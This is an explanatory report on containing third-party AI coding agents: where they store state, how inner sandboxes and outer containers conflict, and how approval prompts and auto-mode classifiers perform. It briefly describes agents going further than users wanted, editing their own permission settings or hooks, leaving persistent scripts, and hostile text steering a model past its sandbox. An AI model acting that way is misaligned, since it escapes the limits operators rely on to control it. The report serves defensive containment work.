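# How vendors' design choices make AI agents hard for others to confine

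## What it takes to confine an agent that someone else built

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and carries them out through tools. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are a common kind. A developer types a request in plain language, and the agent reads the project, edits files and runs programs until it has a result to report. Many companies and public bodies that run agents like these on their own machines want to limit what the agents can read, write and reach over the network.

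An agent's vendor is the company that develops and ships it. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent on its own machines or accounts. The operator is responsible for what the agent does there, but the vendor has already made most of the design decisions, including where the program keeps its files, what it needs from the operating system and which servers it contacts. Regulators and standards bodies are a third party. For questions of governance, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* refers readers to a project on agent identity at NIST, the US standards institute, and to guidance from six agencies led by Australia's cybersecurity centre.

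Containment means that an agent's environment enforces limits on what the agent can do, regardless of what the model decides. Products differ in their containability, which is the extent to which an operator can impose such limits from outside without breaking the product or weakening its other protections.

### One command, from request to execution

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix some failing tests. The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its commands, stores its settings and enforces its permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in OpenAI's agent. The harness builds a prompt from the developer's request, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and some standing instructions, and sends it over the network to the model. The model replies with either a closing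 message to the developer or a request for a tool call, such as running the test suite in a shell.

A model only produces text, so it cannot run the tests itself. OpenAI explains that, in its interface for developers, other software has to invoke the tool and pass the result back. Here that software is the harness, which checks its permission rules, may ask the developer for approval, starts the command as a new process and collects the output. It then adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. One request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

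Operators sometimes overlook that this loop sends everything the agent reads outside the machine, as part of the prompt. Anthropic tells Claude Code's users that their prompts and the files Claude reads go to Anthropic or another configured model provider, with or without a sandbox.

The harness comes with tools for reading and editing files and running shell commands. An operator or developer can add others through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. A local MCP server is a separate process. According to Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code starts it from a command in its configuration.

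The remaining part is the state files, where an agent keeps settings, login credentials, history and memory between sessions. Codex reads its settings from a file in a hidden folder of the user's home directory. Claude Code records every message, tool use and result in a similar folder. At the start of each session it also loads notes it saved in earlier ones, so one run can affect the next.

All of this happens under the developer's own user account. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The operating system treats the agent like any other program that runs with a user's rights, opens files, makes connections and starts other programs. This mostly helps the operator, since mature tools for restraining ordinary programs also work on agents.

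In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) extend the comparison by treating the model as an untrusted user and the agent's runtime as the kernel, the core of an operating system, which stands between users and the machine. A real kernel runs with more privilege than the programs it restricts, but in all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the code that controlled access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed input.

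### The building blocks

Every user account on Linux or macOS has a **home directory**, the folder that holds the user's documents and usually the settings for their programs. On a developer's laptop, it often also holds keys and passwords for other systems.

Programs access files and networks through requests to the kernel, called system calls. A **container** is a group of processes that has its own view of files, users and network but shares the host machine's kernel. A **virtual machine** is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by a layer of software called a hypervisor. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly. The difference between containers and virtual machines matters when a kernel has a flaw, because a container's processes make system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the host. Anthropic uses a virtual machine for Claude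 Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. Code that the agent runs there has its own Linux kernel, filesystem and list of processes, and can access only the host folders that the product mounts for it.

A **user namespace** is a Linux feature that gives a process administrator-like powers inside a private area. According to Linux man-pages' *user_namespaces(7)*, a process can have full privileges for operations inside the namespace while remaining an unprivileged user outside it. This helps sandboxes, which need to rearrange a process's view of the system without asking for the administrator's password. It also opens parts of the kernel that ordinary users could not otherwise reach, so many hosts restrict it. Anthropic warns users that Ubuntu 24.04 and later blocks the namespaces that Claude Code's Linux sandbox needs unless an administrator makes an exception.

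That sandbox relies on **bubblewrap**, a Linux tool that builds sandboxes from namespaces. Bubblewrap starts a command in an empty filesystem, and the calling program adds only the folders the command should see. Arch Linux's copy of the manual, *bwrap(1)*, says the tool requires a user namespace unless an administrator account runs it. Bubblewrap has no security policy of its own, and its *README.md* stresses that the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments the calling program passes. Two agents that both use bubblewrap can therefore protect their operators to very different degrees.

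Two features of the Linux kernel do narrower jobs. **Seccomp** filters which system calls a process may make. Most programs never use a large share of the available calls, so blocking those calls reduces how much of the kernel a misbehaving program can reach, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. **Landlock** lets a process limit which files it may access. Its maintainer explains in *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) that any process can place these restrictions on itself, that its child processes inherit them, and that nothing can lift them afterwards. Landlock doesn't require a user namespace, which makes it attractive on hosts that forbid them. Newer versions can also restrict the use of network ports and namespaces.

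The corresponding mechanism on macOS is **Seatbelt**. According to jmmv.dev (2019), it can restrict file access by path, network access by host and port, and the programs a process may start. Apple had already deprecated its command-line tool by then, but Claude Code and Codex still rely on Seatbelt. It comes with macOS, so their users have nothing extra to install. Linux, which most servers run, takes more work.

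### Inner sandbox and outer boundary

An operator can find these building blocks in two places. The first is the inner sandbox, the restricted environment that the vendor's harness builds around the commands the agent runs. Claude Code's sandbox lets a command read files and write inside the project folder, and it blocks network access by default. Codex's is similar. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes routine commands running freely within the limits and tasks needing approval to go beyond them.

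The outer boundary is the container, virtual machine or other limit that the operator puts around the whole agent, harness included.

An agent's inner sandbox and an operator's outer boundary can use the same kernel features, but they differ in who can make an exception. Anthropic's engineers write that in Claude Code a privileged process sits outside the sandbox and decides, command by command, whether to enforce it. A tired user who clicks "approve", or hostile text that steers the model, can get that process to run a command outside the sandbox. An outer boundary also contains the harness, so a click in the agent's window cannot widen limits that the operator set elsewhere. The inner sandbox also does not cover some of the agent's tools.

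Pirch and colleagues describe a class of products, which they call wrapper variants, that run an existing agent inside a secured runtime because retrofitting security into the agent itself is difficult and error-prone. An operator who puts a vendor's coding agent in a container is in effect building a wrapper by hand.

Both layers are worth having, because an inner sandbox can keep a stray command away from the agent's own settings and credentials, and the outer boundary keeps the agent away from everything else the organisation owns. But the outer layer often blocks kernel features that the inner one needs. Bubblewrap's developers mention an older case of the same problem, in which an outer sandbox can stop some web browsers from sandboxing their own child processes.

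### Why approval prompts are not enough

When Claude Code first shipped, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write, run shell commands or use the network. In principle, this gave users control over every risky step, but Anthropic's telemetry showed in 2026 that they approved about 93% of the prompts. The company's engineers call the problem approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt the more prompts they see. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

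A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides stronger evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

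The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing at stake, so the rate for developers on real projects may well be better. Anthropic also published the result to support a feature it was about to switch on. The drop over the course of a session is harder to dismiss, because it is what fatigue would look like. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they don't approve everything automatically. The constant requests to approve individual commands seem to be what tires them.

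Anthropic's answer has been to hand most approvals to a second model. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions in Claude Code, a classifier reviews each risky action and blocks the ones it rates as dangerous. It stopped 89% of the commands used in the experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. An operator can reasonably prefer the classifier to a bored human, but it judges actions one at a time and will miss some bad ones. For that reason, Anthropic does not count it as an isolation boundary, and tells users that a boundary still adds protection when the agent runs unattended. A quarter of interactive sessions start in another mode, bypass mode, which skips the prompts without using a classifier instead. Anthropic tells users always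 to run this mode inside an isolation boundary, because the boundary is what protects the system.

Containment does not depend on a person or a model making the right decision. If a password never enters the agent's environment, the agent cannot leak it, even if a user is careless, the model makes a mistake or an attacker intervenes. An internal exercise at Anthropic found cases that only limits in the environment would have stopped.

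Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing also cut permission prompts by 84% in use by Anthropic's own staff. That figure doesn't directly measure harm prevented, but fewer prompts still help an operator because those that remain are more likely to be reviewed properly. The article also argues that a sandbox must restrict both file and network access. Otherwise, a compromised agent could send out any file it can read over an open network, or use unrestricted file access to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

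Approval is still useful inside the boundary. An agent that may write to a project can also ruin it, and a container cannot block bad edits while allowing good ones.

### An agent written for a laptop

Vendors choose a form of isolation to suit the users they expect, and Anthropic has made a different choice for each of three products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic gave Claude Cowork a virtual machine because it did not expect office workers to judge shell commands. Claude Code combines a sandbox with human approval because Anthropic reasons that the average user is a developer who can read such commands and already installs untrusted software several times a week.

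That design is sensible for a developer's own laptop. But an operator may run the same program on a build server with a read-only disk, an account that has few rights, a strict firewall and nobody watching the screen. The operator then needs to know whether the agent and its own protections still work there.

What it takes to confine an agent that someone else built depends on several assumptions vendors make about how it will run. One is that the home directory is writable. Claude Code needs to write to its settings there, and also to a temporary folder. Another is that the harness is allowed to create user namespaces, which Codex's bundled Linux sandbox helper requires. Vendors also assume that the agent has a real user's rights and can reach the vendor. Claude Code needs access to the address of Anthropic's model service, plus two more domains for anyone who signs in with an account. Finally,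 vendors assume that a person is present to approve actions. When auto mode blocks too many actions in an unattended run, Claude Code ends the process because there is nobody to ask.

Most of the public evidence on how these assumptions fail comes from coding agents, whose documentation and issue trackers are the most open. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex's command-line version and records many of its design decisions in public discussions, and Anthropic has released the software underneath its sandbox. Other agents may behave differently. Pirch and colleagues studied general-purpose assistants in the style of the open-source OpenClaw, which users can extend with third-party add-ons, and found that several of the assistants' protections failed in tests. They left out coding agents because they considered them more tightly controlled. If they are right, coding agents are easier to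 confine than these assistants.

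## Locating the agent's state files and moving them out of the home directory

To limit what an agent may write, an operator first has to find out which files it already writes. This rarely comes up on a developer's laptop, because the whole home directory is writable and the files collect in hidden folders there. On a server with a read-only disk, or in a container that starts from a clean image each time, the operator has to decide whether to make each file read-only, keep it on persistent storage, or let it disappear when the container stops.

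Vendors' documentation gives the locations of most state files. Sorting the files is harder, because agents store very different kinds of files in one folder and sometimes mix different kinds of information in one file.

### What the agents write, and where

Claude Code keeps most of its files in `~/.claude`, a folder in the user's home directory. The user writes some of them, such as the settings file and standing instructions. Claude Code adds transcripts, prompt history, file snapshots, caches and logs, and the login credentials can be stored there too. Anthropic warns that the transcripts are unencrypted, so any password that a command prints ends up on disk in plain text. Claude Code deletes most transcripts after 30 days by default, but it keeps its memory notes until someone removes them.

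The file `~/.claude.json` sits next to that folder. It has an entry for each project, and Anthropic says some MCP server settings are stored there rather than in the project's own file. Anthropic also lists it among the files that hold a user's sign-in details, preferences and plugins, and tells users not to delete it.

Claude Code keeps some files elsewhere. Its scratchpad, a folder for drafts and helper scripts that lasts about as long as the session's transcript, is in the system's temporary directory. Anthropic says that when Claude Code saves a setting for a single project, it also adds that settings file to the user's global Git ignore list. A diagnostic command can dump the agent's process memory to a file containing the full conversation and any credentials the process held. Neither the automatic cleanup nor the purge command removes that file.

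Codex stores its state in `~/.codex`. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, this folder commonly holds the user's settings, a history file, logs and caches. Login details are stored either in a plaintext file in the same folder or in the operating system's credential store, according to OpenAI's *Authentication*.

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, has a similar folder, `~/.openclaw`. It holds settings, plugins, credentials and a workspace of text files that define the assistant's personality and rules and store its long-term memory. The agent reads the workspace files at the start of every session, according to NVIDIA's *Understand Sandbox State*, so they serve as both instructions and data.

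All three agents let the operator move the main folder by setting an environment variable, a named value that a program reads when it starts.

| Agent | What it keeps there | Default location | Variable that moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Settings, transcripts, memory, credentials | `~/.claude` | `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` |
| Claude Code | Preferences, project entries, some MCP servers | `~/.claude.json` | Unclear |
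| Claude Code | Scratchpad | System temporary directory | `CLAUDE_CODE_TMPDIR` |
| Codex | Settings, login, logs, sessions, skills | `~/.codex` | `CODEX_HOME` |
| Codex | Database files | Same as `CODEX_HOME` | `CODEX_SQLITE_HOME` |
| Codex | The `codex` command itself | `~/.local/bin` on macOS and Linux | `CODEX_INSTALL_DIR` |
| OpenClaw | Settings, plugins, memory, credentials | `~/.openclaw` | `OPENCLAW_STATE_DIR` |

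The table says "unclear" because Anthropic states that `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` moves every `~/.claude` path, but doesn't make clear whether that includes `~/.claude.json`. Its description of the sandbox allows for a relocated folder but still lists `~/.claude.json` at its usual path. An operator can check by setting the variable, starting the agent with an empty home directory, using it for a while and seeing which files appear there. The test is worth repeating after upgrades.

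Codex's main variable, `CODEX_HOME`, covers more of the agent's files, but OpenAI's *Environment variables* describes a few complications. The directory must already exist, so a container that starts with an empty volume needs a step to create it. The database files are also stored there unless a separate location is set. If that location is a relative path, Codex resolves it from the agent's working directory, which could put a database inside a project. OpenAI's standalone installer also keeps its package cache under `CODEX_HOME`, so an operator who uses it and makes the folder writable for session logs also makes part of the software installation writable.

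### Why a read-only rule doesn't work

If the operator mounts `~/.claude` read-only to stop the agent from changing its own rules, Claude Code can no longer save transcripts or memory notes there. If the folder is writable, the agent can edit the settings file that defines which commands it may run without asking. The folder can also hold hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points in a session.

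A more careful operator could leave the folder writable and mount just the settings file read-only. This partly works, but Claude Code then can't remember a preference when a user asks it to. The same approach doesn't work for `~/.claude.json`, which holds both MCP server entries and Claude Code's records for each project. An operator would like to lock the server entries, because they tell the harness to start programs, but the project records have to change. Mounts and file permissions apply to whole files, so the operator has to allow both kinds of change or neither.

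Codex keeps its settings and login details in separate files, which makes them easier to manage. But according to OpenAI, when a user signs in with a ChatGPT account, Codex refreshes the login tokens during use. Any file that stores those tokens presumably has to stay writable. On a laptop, the operating system's credential store would remove the need for that file, but a minimal container usually doesn't have one.

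The most practical answer is to keep the important rules outside the home folder. In Claude Code, managed settings delivered by an administrator take precedence over nearly everything in the user folder. Codex reads system-wide settings from `/etc/codex`, and OpenAI's *Permissions* describes managed requirements that restrict which permission profiles a user may select. The operator can then leave the home folder writable, because changes there cannot override the managed rules. Some risk remains, because Claude Code merges some lists from users' settings with the administrator's, and a writable folder still holds memory and instructions that shape the next session.

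### How vendors protect their own configuration

Anthropic and OpenAI both deal with the same problem inside their sandboxes. Claude Code's sandbox lets a command write to the project folder, except to files from which Claude Code loads settings or code. Anthropic explains that a command could otherwise grant itself permissions or add a program that Claude Code would later run outside the sandbox. The protected files include the project's settings, skills and hooks, shell startup files, and the settings folders of some code editors. In the home directory, they include most of `~/.claude`, the separate `~/.claude.json` and the credential store. Operators cannot exempt a single path without turning off all of the sandbox's file restrictions.

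Codex has a shorter list of protected paths. In a writable workspace, it keeps the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders and everything in them read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The `.codex` folder can hold project settings and hooks, which Codex loads once the user marks the project as trusted.

In both products, the harness can update its own files, but the commands it starts cannot. An operator can't easily reproduce this from outside with a container, because the harness and its commands run as the same user and a read-only mount blocks writes from both. This is one reason to keep the inner sandbox enabled when running the agent in a container.

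Anthropic documents several side effects of this protection. On Linux, the sandbox cannot block writes to a file that doesn't exist yet, so it puts an empty, read-only placeholder there while a command runs and removes it afterwards. If something kills the session before the cleanup, the placeholder stays. Later sessions make it read-only again each time they start, so Claude Code can no longer save settings to that path, and the user's "Yes, and don't ask again" choice never takes effect. Anthropic advises running Claude Code's diagnostic command, which lists leftover placeholders, and deleting them while no other session is open in the project. Versions before 2.1.257 left them behind without warning. The problem probably affects servers more than laptops, since job schedulers routinely kill processes that exceed their time limit.

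Protecting files can also interfere with Git. Switching branches or merging can require Git to replace a protected file, such as one of the project's skills, and the command then fails with an "unable to unlink old" error. Claude may offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. If the operator has disabled such retries, a person has to run the command in another terminal, which is awkward in an unattended job. The problem is milder in Codex, but OpenAI notes that when `.git` is read-only, even `git commit` may need approval to run outside the sandbox.

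Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing a top-level file named `config`, because certain files could turn the project folder into a special kind of Git repository. On Linux, it also deletes any top-level `objects` or `refs` folder that appears while a command is running. A build that uses one of these ordinary names would fail or lose its output, and the developer might take some time to work out why.

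### One stray file on a shared cluster

Eclipse Che is open-source software that gives developers workspaces in containers on a shared cluster. It runs on Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines. The containers are temporary, so any data Claude Code needs to keep must be stored on a separate volume. Eclipse Che's *Troubleshoot Claude Code configuration persistence* describes what can go wrong. Several of the remedies cause another problem, and much of the trouble comes from the single file beside the folder.

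A workspace can mount the `.claude` folder straight from the volume, but mounting `.claude.json` the same way causes a problem on a new volume. The file doesn't exist yet, so Kubernetes creates a directory at the mount point instead. Claude Code then fails to start, or reports that `.claude.json` is not a valid file. Nobody can replace the directory from inside the container, because it is mounted. Eclipse Che offers two remedies. The operator can run a short-lived container to create the file in advance, or can copy the file into place instead of mounting it directly.

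Operators who create the file in advance may well leave it empty, which causes a different error. Claude Code expects JSON, a structured text format, and an empty file isn't valid JSON, so on first start it reports that its configuration is corrupted. Putting a pair of curly brackets in the file, the smallest valid content, prevents the error. A developer who already has the error can choose to reset the configuration when prompted, and the prompt won't come back, but an unattended job has nobody to answer it.

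The short-lived container can cause a separate problem on clusters that span several data-centre zones. Kubernetes may create the volume in one zone, and ordinary block storage can't be used from another. The workspace then fails to start, with a message that no available machine matches the volume. To fix this, the operator stops the workspaces that use the volume, deletes and recreates the volume, and lets the workspace use it first. A startup command inside the workspace can then create the file. If the problem recurs, Eclipse Che recommends the copying approach.

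OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, gives the containers in each project a random user ID as a security measure. If a process with a different user or group ID created the files on the volume, Claude Code may be unable to write to them, and the developer sees an error about a session folder inside `.claude`. Claude Code can write to the files when they belong to group 0 and the container runs in that group, as is usual on OpenShift. An ordinary user isn't allowed to correct a wrong group, so the remedy is again to delete the volume, recreate it and let a workspace create the files.

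Copying the files avoids both the directory problem and the zone problem. The operator mounts the volume in a temporary folder, and a startup command copies the files from there into the home directory. But Claude Code then changes only the copies, so any MCP servers a developer has added are gone after the next restart. Eclipse Che tells users to copy the files back before stopping the workspace. Someone has to remember to do that or automate it, and any changes not yet copied back are lost if the workspace crashes.

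Many volumes attach to only one machine at a time, so a developer's second workspace cannot start on another machine if it mounts the same volume. The developer can run one workspace at a time, pay for storage that several machines can share, or specify which workspaces mount the volume.

Anthropic did not cause all of these problems. Kubernetes would create directories, and OpenShift would assign random IDs, whatever agent was running. But if Claude Code kept everything in one folder, the operator could mount that folder without creating a separate file in advance. This would prevent the errors caused by an empty file or by a directory created in its place. The ownership and sharing problems would remain.

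### A read-only home, tried and reversed

NVIDIA went further with NemoClaw, its package for running OpenClaw and some other agents in a sandbox. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Image Hardening* describes a design in which Landlock made the agent's whole home directory read-only, and OpenClaw's settings folder was read-only too. A second folder, `.openclaw-data`, held everything that had to change. Symbolic links, which point from one file path to another, led there from the settings folder, so OpenClaw could keep using its usual paths. NVIDIA wanted to stop agents from leaving scripts to run later, altering their own environment or hiding files that would persist between runs.

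This took a lot of work, partly because Git, Python, the npm package manager and the command shell also wrote to the home directory. The developer who proposed the change, prekshivyas (2026), in *fix(sandbox): restrict /sandbox to read-only via Landlock*, ended up using 14 environment variables to send these programs to the temporary folder instead. During the work, a reviewer warned that any write the variables missed would fail outright, and asked for a test with a real agent session. prekshivyas checked the programs installed in the image and requested 24 test cases. OpenClaw's gateway, its central background service, was also writing logs and credentials to places that had no link to the writable folder, and those writes failed silently until the developer added the links.

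Even a complete set of links would not have helped users who needed to change the locked file itself. Users normally turn on web search in OpenClaw with a setup command that ends by writing to the main settings file. mercl-lau, in *[MacOS 26.0.1] unable config the web search in sandbox using cil*, reported that this step failed in NemoClaw with a permission error. mercl-lau accepts that the lock was meant to protect the gateway's secrets, but asks for either a locked core with a separate writable file for users' own tool settings or clear instructions for configuring them another way.

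NVIDIA has since made the home directory and OpenClaw's settings folder writable by default. NVIDIA's *Review Sandbox Hardening* tells users, "This writable default is intentional," and *Understand Filesystem Controls* explains that the agent should be able to manage its own settings, install skills and use the standard places in a home directory. System folders stay read-only, and so do the blueprints, the files from which NemoClaw sets up the sandbox. NVIDIA acknowledges that an agent able to edit its gateway settings could send its model requests to an attacker's server.

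For always-on assistants that handle sensitive work, NVIDIA recommends locking the settings after the initial setup. The lock covers plugins, skills, hooks, memory and the workspace, but leaves the session folders writable so that the agent can still run. This looks like a better fit for programs such as OpenClaw than the earlier layout, because the agent can write nearly everywhere during setup, when it needs to, and the operator doesn't have to predict every write in advance. Until someone removes the lock, however, the agent can't learn anything lasting or install anything new.

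In the newer layout, NemoClaw stores the home directory on a volume that survives restarts. When it rebuilds the sandbox, it transfers the whole directory to the new one. NVIDIA says that if NemoClaw cannot archive everything, it stops before replacing the old sandbox rather than continuing with a partial backup. Destroying the sandbox deletes the whole directory.

Both layouts depend on kernel support for Landlock, and NemoClaw silently skips its Landlock rules on kernels without it. NVIDIA warned that, under the old design, the agent could then write to files that the policy listed as read-only.

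### Would a standard layout help?

Desktop Linux has long had a convention for separating these files, the freedesktop.org project's XDG Base Directory specification. Configuration goes in `~/.config`, data worth keeping in `~/.local/share`, state such as logs and command history in `~/.local/state`, and anything the program can recreate in `~/.cache`. Each location has its own environment variable, so an administrator can move one without moving the others.

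An agent that followed the specification closely would be much easier for an operator to manage. The operator could make the configuration folder read-only, keep the data folder on a persistent volume, and delete the cache with the container. They could keep or delete the state folder, depending on whether they wanted transcripts as a record or saw them as a store of leaked passwords. NemoClaw now uses the standard folders for user configuration and application data inside its sandbox.

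The specification has no separate category for credentials, though, which are the files an operator most wants to isolate. It also leaves unclear what counts as configuration. When a user clicks "don't ask again", the agent changes a rule about its own permissions mid-session. A read-only configuration folder would block that change, which some operators would welcome but some developers would report as a bug. The specification doesn't cover project folders, so vendors would still have to protect the settings files there. Programs can also ignore the specification, because it is only a convention. NemoClaw's read-only home, for example, needed separate variables for Git, npm and Python on top of the XDG ones.

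An operator can also move an agent's folder to `~/.config` without separating its settings from the files it writes. Home Manager, a tool for describing a user's setup in configuration files, can place Claude Code's folder there, according to MyNixOS's *programs.claude-code.configDir*. It sets `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR`, which moves the transcripts and memory notes along with the settings. This tidies the home directory, but the operator still has a single folder that needs to be locked to protect the settings and writable so the agent can save its transcripts and notes.

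Vendors have good reasons to keep a fixed folder in the home directory. Support pages can give one path that works on almost every machine, and users know what to back up. Codex's command-line program and its editor extension share one saved login, which is convenient for developers who use both. Other companies' tools also rely on the location. ClawMem, a memory add-on for OpenClaw, used to install itself in `~/.openclaw` even when the user had moved the folder, so the agent couldn't find the add-on. ClawMem's *Release Notes* record a fix in version 0.10.4. A vendor that split its folder into four would probably break many such add-ons, and would have to migrate every existing user's files.

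Vendors could help operators a lot without moving any files, by publishing a full list of what their agents write. NVIDIA has a table of the files that NemoClaw keeps on the host machine, with each file's purpose and whether it is safe to delete. Anthropic's list for Claude Code is nearly as useful, since it separates the files the program cleans up from those it keeps. Anthropic could also state whether `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` moves `~/.claude.json`, so that operators don't have to test this themselves.

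## Running the vendor's sandbox inside the operator's container

When an operator runs a coding agent in a Linux container, the agent's own sandbox often stops working. The harness has to create namespaces and mount filesystems to build that sandbox, but a well-secured container blocks both, and the host may add more restrictions. The operator can loosen these restrictions, accept a weaker inner sandbox or turn the inner sandbox off, but each option reduces protection.

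### Why the two layers conflict

Codex is a useful example because OpenAI has published how its Linux sandbox works. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, a helper program runs each command through bubblewrap, which sets up a restricted environment. Bubblewrap first creates a user namespace, which it needs for the remaining steps. It also creates a separate process namespace and, if the command shouldn't have direct network access, a network namespace. It makes the whole filesystem read-only, then restores write access to the folders the command may change, except for protected folders inside them such as `.git`. It then mounts a fresh copy of `/proc`, the virtual folder in which Linux lists running processes, so that the command can see only the processes in its own sandbox. The helper also filters the command's network calls and stops it from gaining new privileges.

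Bubblewrap usually fails at the first step in a Docker container with default settings. Docker, a common tool for building and running containers, applies a seccomp filter to each one. The filter lists the system calls that programs may make and refuses all others with a permission error. By Docker's count, it blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls, including those bubblewrap needs to create namespaces, mount filesystems and change a process's root folder.

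Most of those calls also require an administrator privilege that Docker withholds from containers by default, so they would fail even without the filter. But the kernel normally lets any account create a user namespace, so the filter is what stops a container from creating one. In Datadog Security Labs' *Container security fundamentals part 6*, a utility that creates namespaces fails in a standard container and succeeds in one without the filter.

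Bubblewrap can still fail when the container allows namespaces. Anthropic describes a case where it can't mount `/proc` because the container is unprivileged. Container tools usually hide sensitive parts of a container's own `/proc`, and the kernel won't let an unprivileged process mount a fresh copy that would reveal them.

The host's rules also apply inside the container, because containers share the host's kernel. According to Ubuntu, version 24.04 lets any program create a user namespace but denies it additional powers inside. Bubblewrap can therefore create the namespace but can't do what it needs the namespace for. Ubuntu introduced the restriction because attackers have long used these namespaces to exploit kernel flaws.

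An earlier patch, which Debian and other distributions also carried, could only turn the feature off for the whole system. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* explains that this broke desktop environments and container tools, so the patch was suitable only for emergencies. The newer restriction uses AppArmor, a Linux security system that limits programs according to individual profiles, so an administrator can exempt the programs that need user namespaces. Ubuntu accepts that the protection is imperfect and describes it as a compromise between security and usability.

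Other software can change the host's behaviour without the operator noticing. Canonical, Ubuntu's publisher, warns that its container manager LXD disables the whole restriction while LXD is running. The same agent in the same container image can therefore have a working sandbox on one server but not on another.

### What each choice leaves in place

The table compares the three choices for an agent in an otherwise ordinary, unprivileged container.

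| Protection | Loosen the container | Weaken the inner sandbox | Switch the inner sandbox off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The container keeps the agent away from the host's files | Yes, if it stays unprivileged | Yes | Yes |
| The container blocks risky kernel features | Partly, or hardly at all if the operator removes the filter | Yes, except those the inner sandbox still needs | Yes |
| Commands cannot change the agent's own settings | Yes | Yes, but less securely | No |
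| Commands have network limits of their own | Yes | Yes, but less securely | No |
| Commands cannot see the container's other processes | Yes | No | No |

An operator who loosens the outer boundary can limit the damage by making a narrow exception, which is easier on an Ubuntu host than in Docker. For Ubuntu 24.04, both Anthropic and OpenAI describe loading an AppArmor profile that lets bubblewrap use user namespaces. Anthropic notes that its profile covers only bubblewrap, not the commands that run inside the sandbox. OpenAI says Ubuntu 25.04 comes with a suitable profile. If the profile is missing or doesn't help, OpenAI's only other suggestion is to turn off the restriction on user namespaces for the whole host. On a shared server, that would remove the protection from every other program.

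Docker's filter applies to a whole container. If the operator changes it so that bubblewrap can create namespaces, then MCP servers, build scripts and any malicious package in the container can create them too. Docker recommends keeping the default filter.

Removing the filter entirely lifts much more than the restriction on namespaces. The default filter also blocks io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data, because flaws in it have allowed programs to break out of containers. In 2026 Docker added a rule that blocks part of the kernel's cryptographic interface, after a flaw there let programs gain privileges inside a container. The agents' own sandboxes don't replace these protections. Codex's seccomp filter deals with network calls, and the optional one in Claude Code blocks a type of local connection between programs.

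A custom filter that permits only the calls the sandbox needs would be a reasonable compromise. But it replaces Docker's default, so someone has to maintain it. An operator who copied the default before Docker added the cryptographic rule, then added an exception for namespaces, would not get the new rule until someone merged it into the copy.

### Two Cursor users with the same configuration

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, explains that on Linux Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp directly. Cursor also places the user's project in an overlay filesystem, a layer on top of the real files, where it can replace any files the user has told it to ignore with copies that commands can't read or change.

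Cursor's sandbox as a whole still needs a user namespace, so it runs into the same restrictions as the others. Losing it means more interruptions, since Betts and colleagues report that sandboxed agents stop for approval 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. They also report that a third of requests on supported platforms run in the sandbox.

When Cursor starts on Linux, it tests whether the sandbox works. If the test fails, Cursor removes the sandbox option from the menu that controls how the agent runs commands. The user can still have the agent ask before every command, use a list of approved commands, or run everything. A user who wanted fewer interruptions might well choose the last option, which has neither prompts nor a sandbox. In *Sandbox option is missing in Auto-run mode on Ubuntu*, Cursor's staff tell a user that this is "expected behavior, not a bug." Codex instead shows a warning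 at startup when its helper can't create the namespace it needs.

The vendor's configuration can break the sandbox, as the operator's hardening can. In *Linux*, another thread on Cursor's forum, staff describe a known issue that affects many users on Ubuntu 24.04 and later. A reply in *Agent CLI* traces one case to the AppArmor profile that Cursor supplies. Cursor had left out the permission to create user namespaces so that the profile would work with older versions of AppArmor, and newer versions then blocked the sandbox.

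*Sandbox mode unavailable in Dev Container unless disabling security options* gives the clearest account of the conflict with containers. The user who started the thread was working on a Mac, in a development container built on an Ubuntu 24.04 image. A development container packages a project's tools so that a whole team can work in the same environment. Colleagues with an identical project configuration had the sandbox option, but this user didn't. The user found by experimenting that the option came back when Docker's system-call filter was off, and asked what determined whether it appeared and what a secure setup would look like.

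A Cursor employee explained the startup test and confirmed that Docker's default filter blocks the calls needed to create namespaces. The colleagues' machines might have a different Docker version, Docker settings or kernel. The employee said that removing the filter would work and that, although this was broader than necessary, "for a dev container that's generally acceptable." A team with stricter requirements could write a filter that allowed only the necessary calls.

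The user then compared the two setups and found that the colleague's container had Docker-in-Docker, which lets a container run other containers. This feature normally requires far more privileges than an ordinary container has, and the user had already noticed that the colleague's container seemed to be privileged even though nobody had explicitly configured it that way. When the user turned on the same feature, the sandbox option appeared immediately.

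The colleague's inner sandbox worked because the container around it was much weaker. Nobody on the team appears to have chosen this. Cursor's menu would have made the colleague's machine look like the better protected of the two.

The user didn't want to depend on Docker-in-Docker or run without the filter. The final post is a request to Cursor for a minimal seccomp profile, or at least a list of the system calls the sandbox needs, and mentions teams in regulated environments. It has no reply, and Cursor doesn't appear to have published such a profile.

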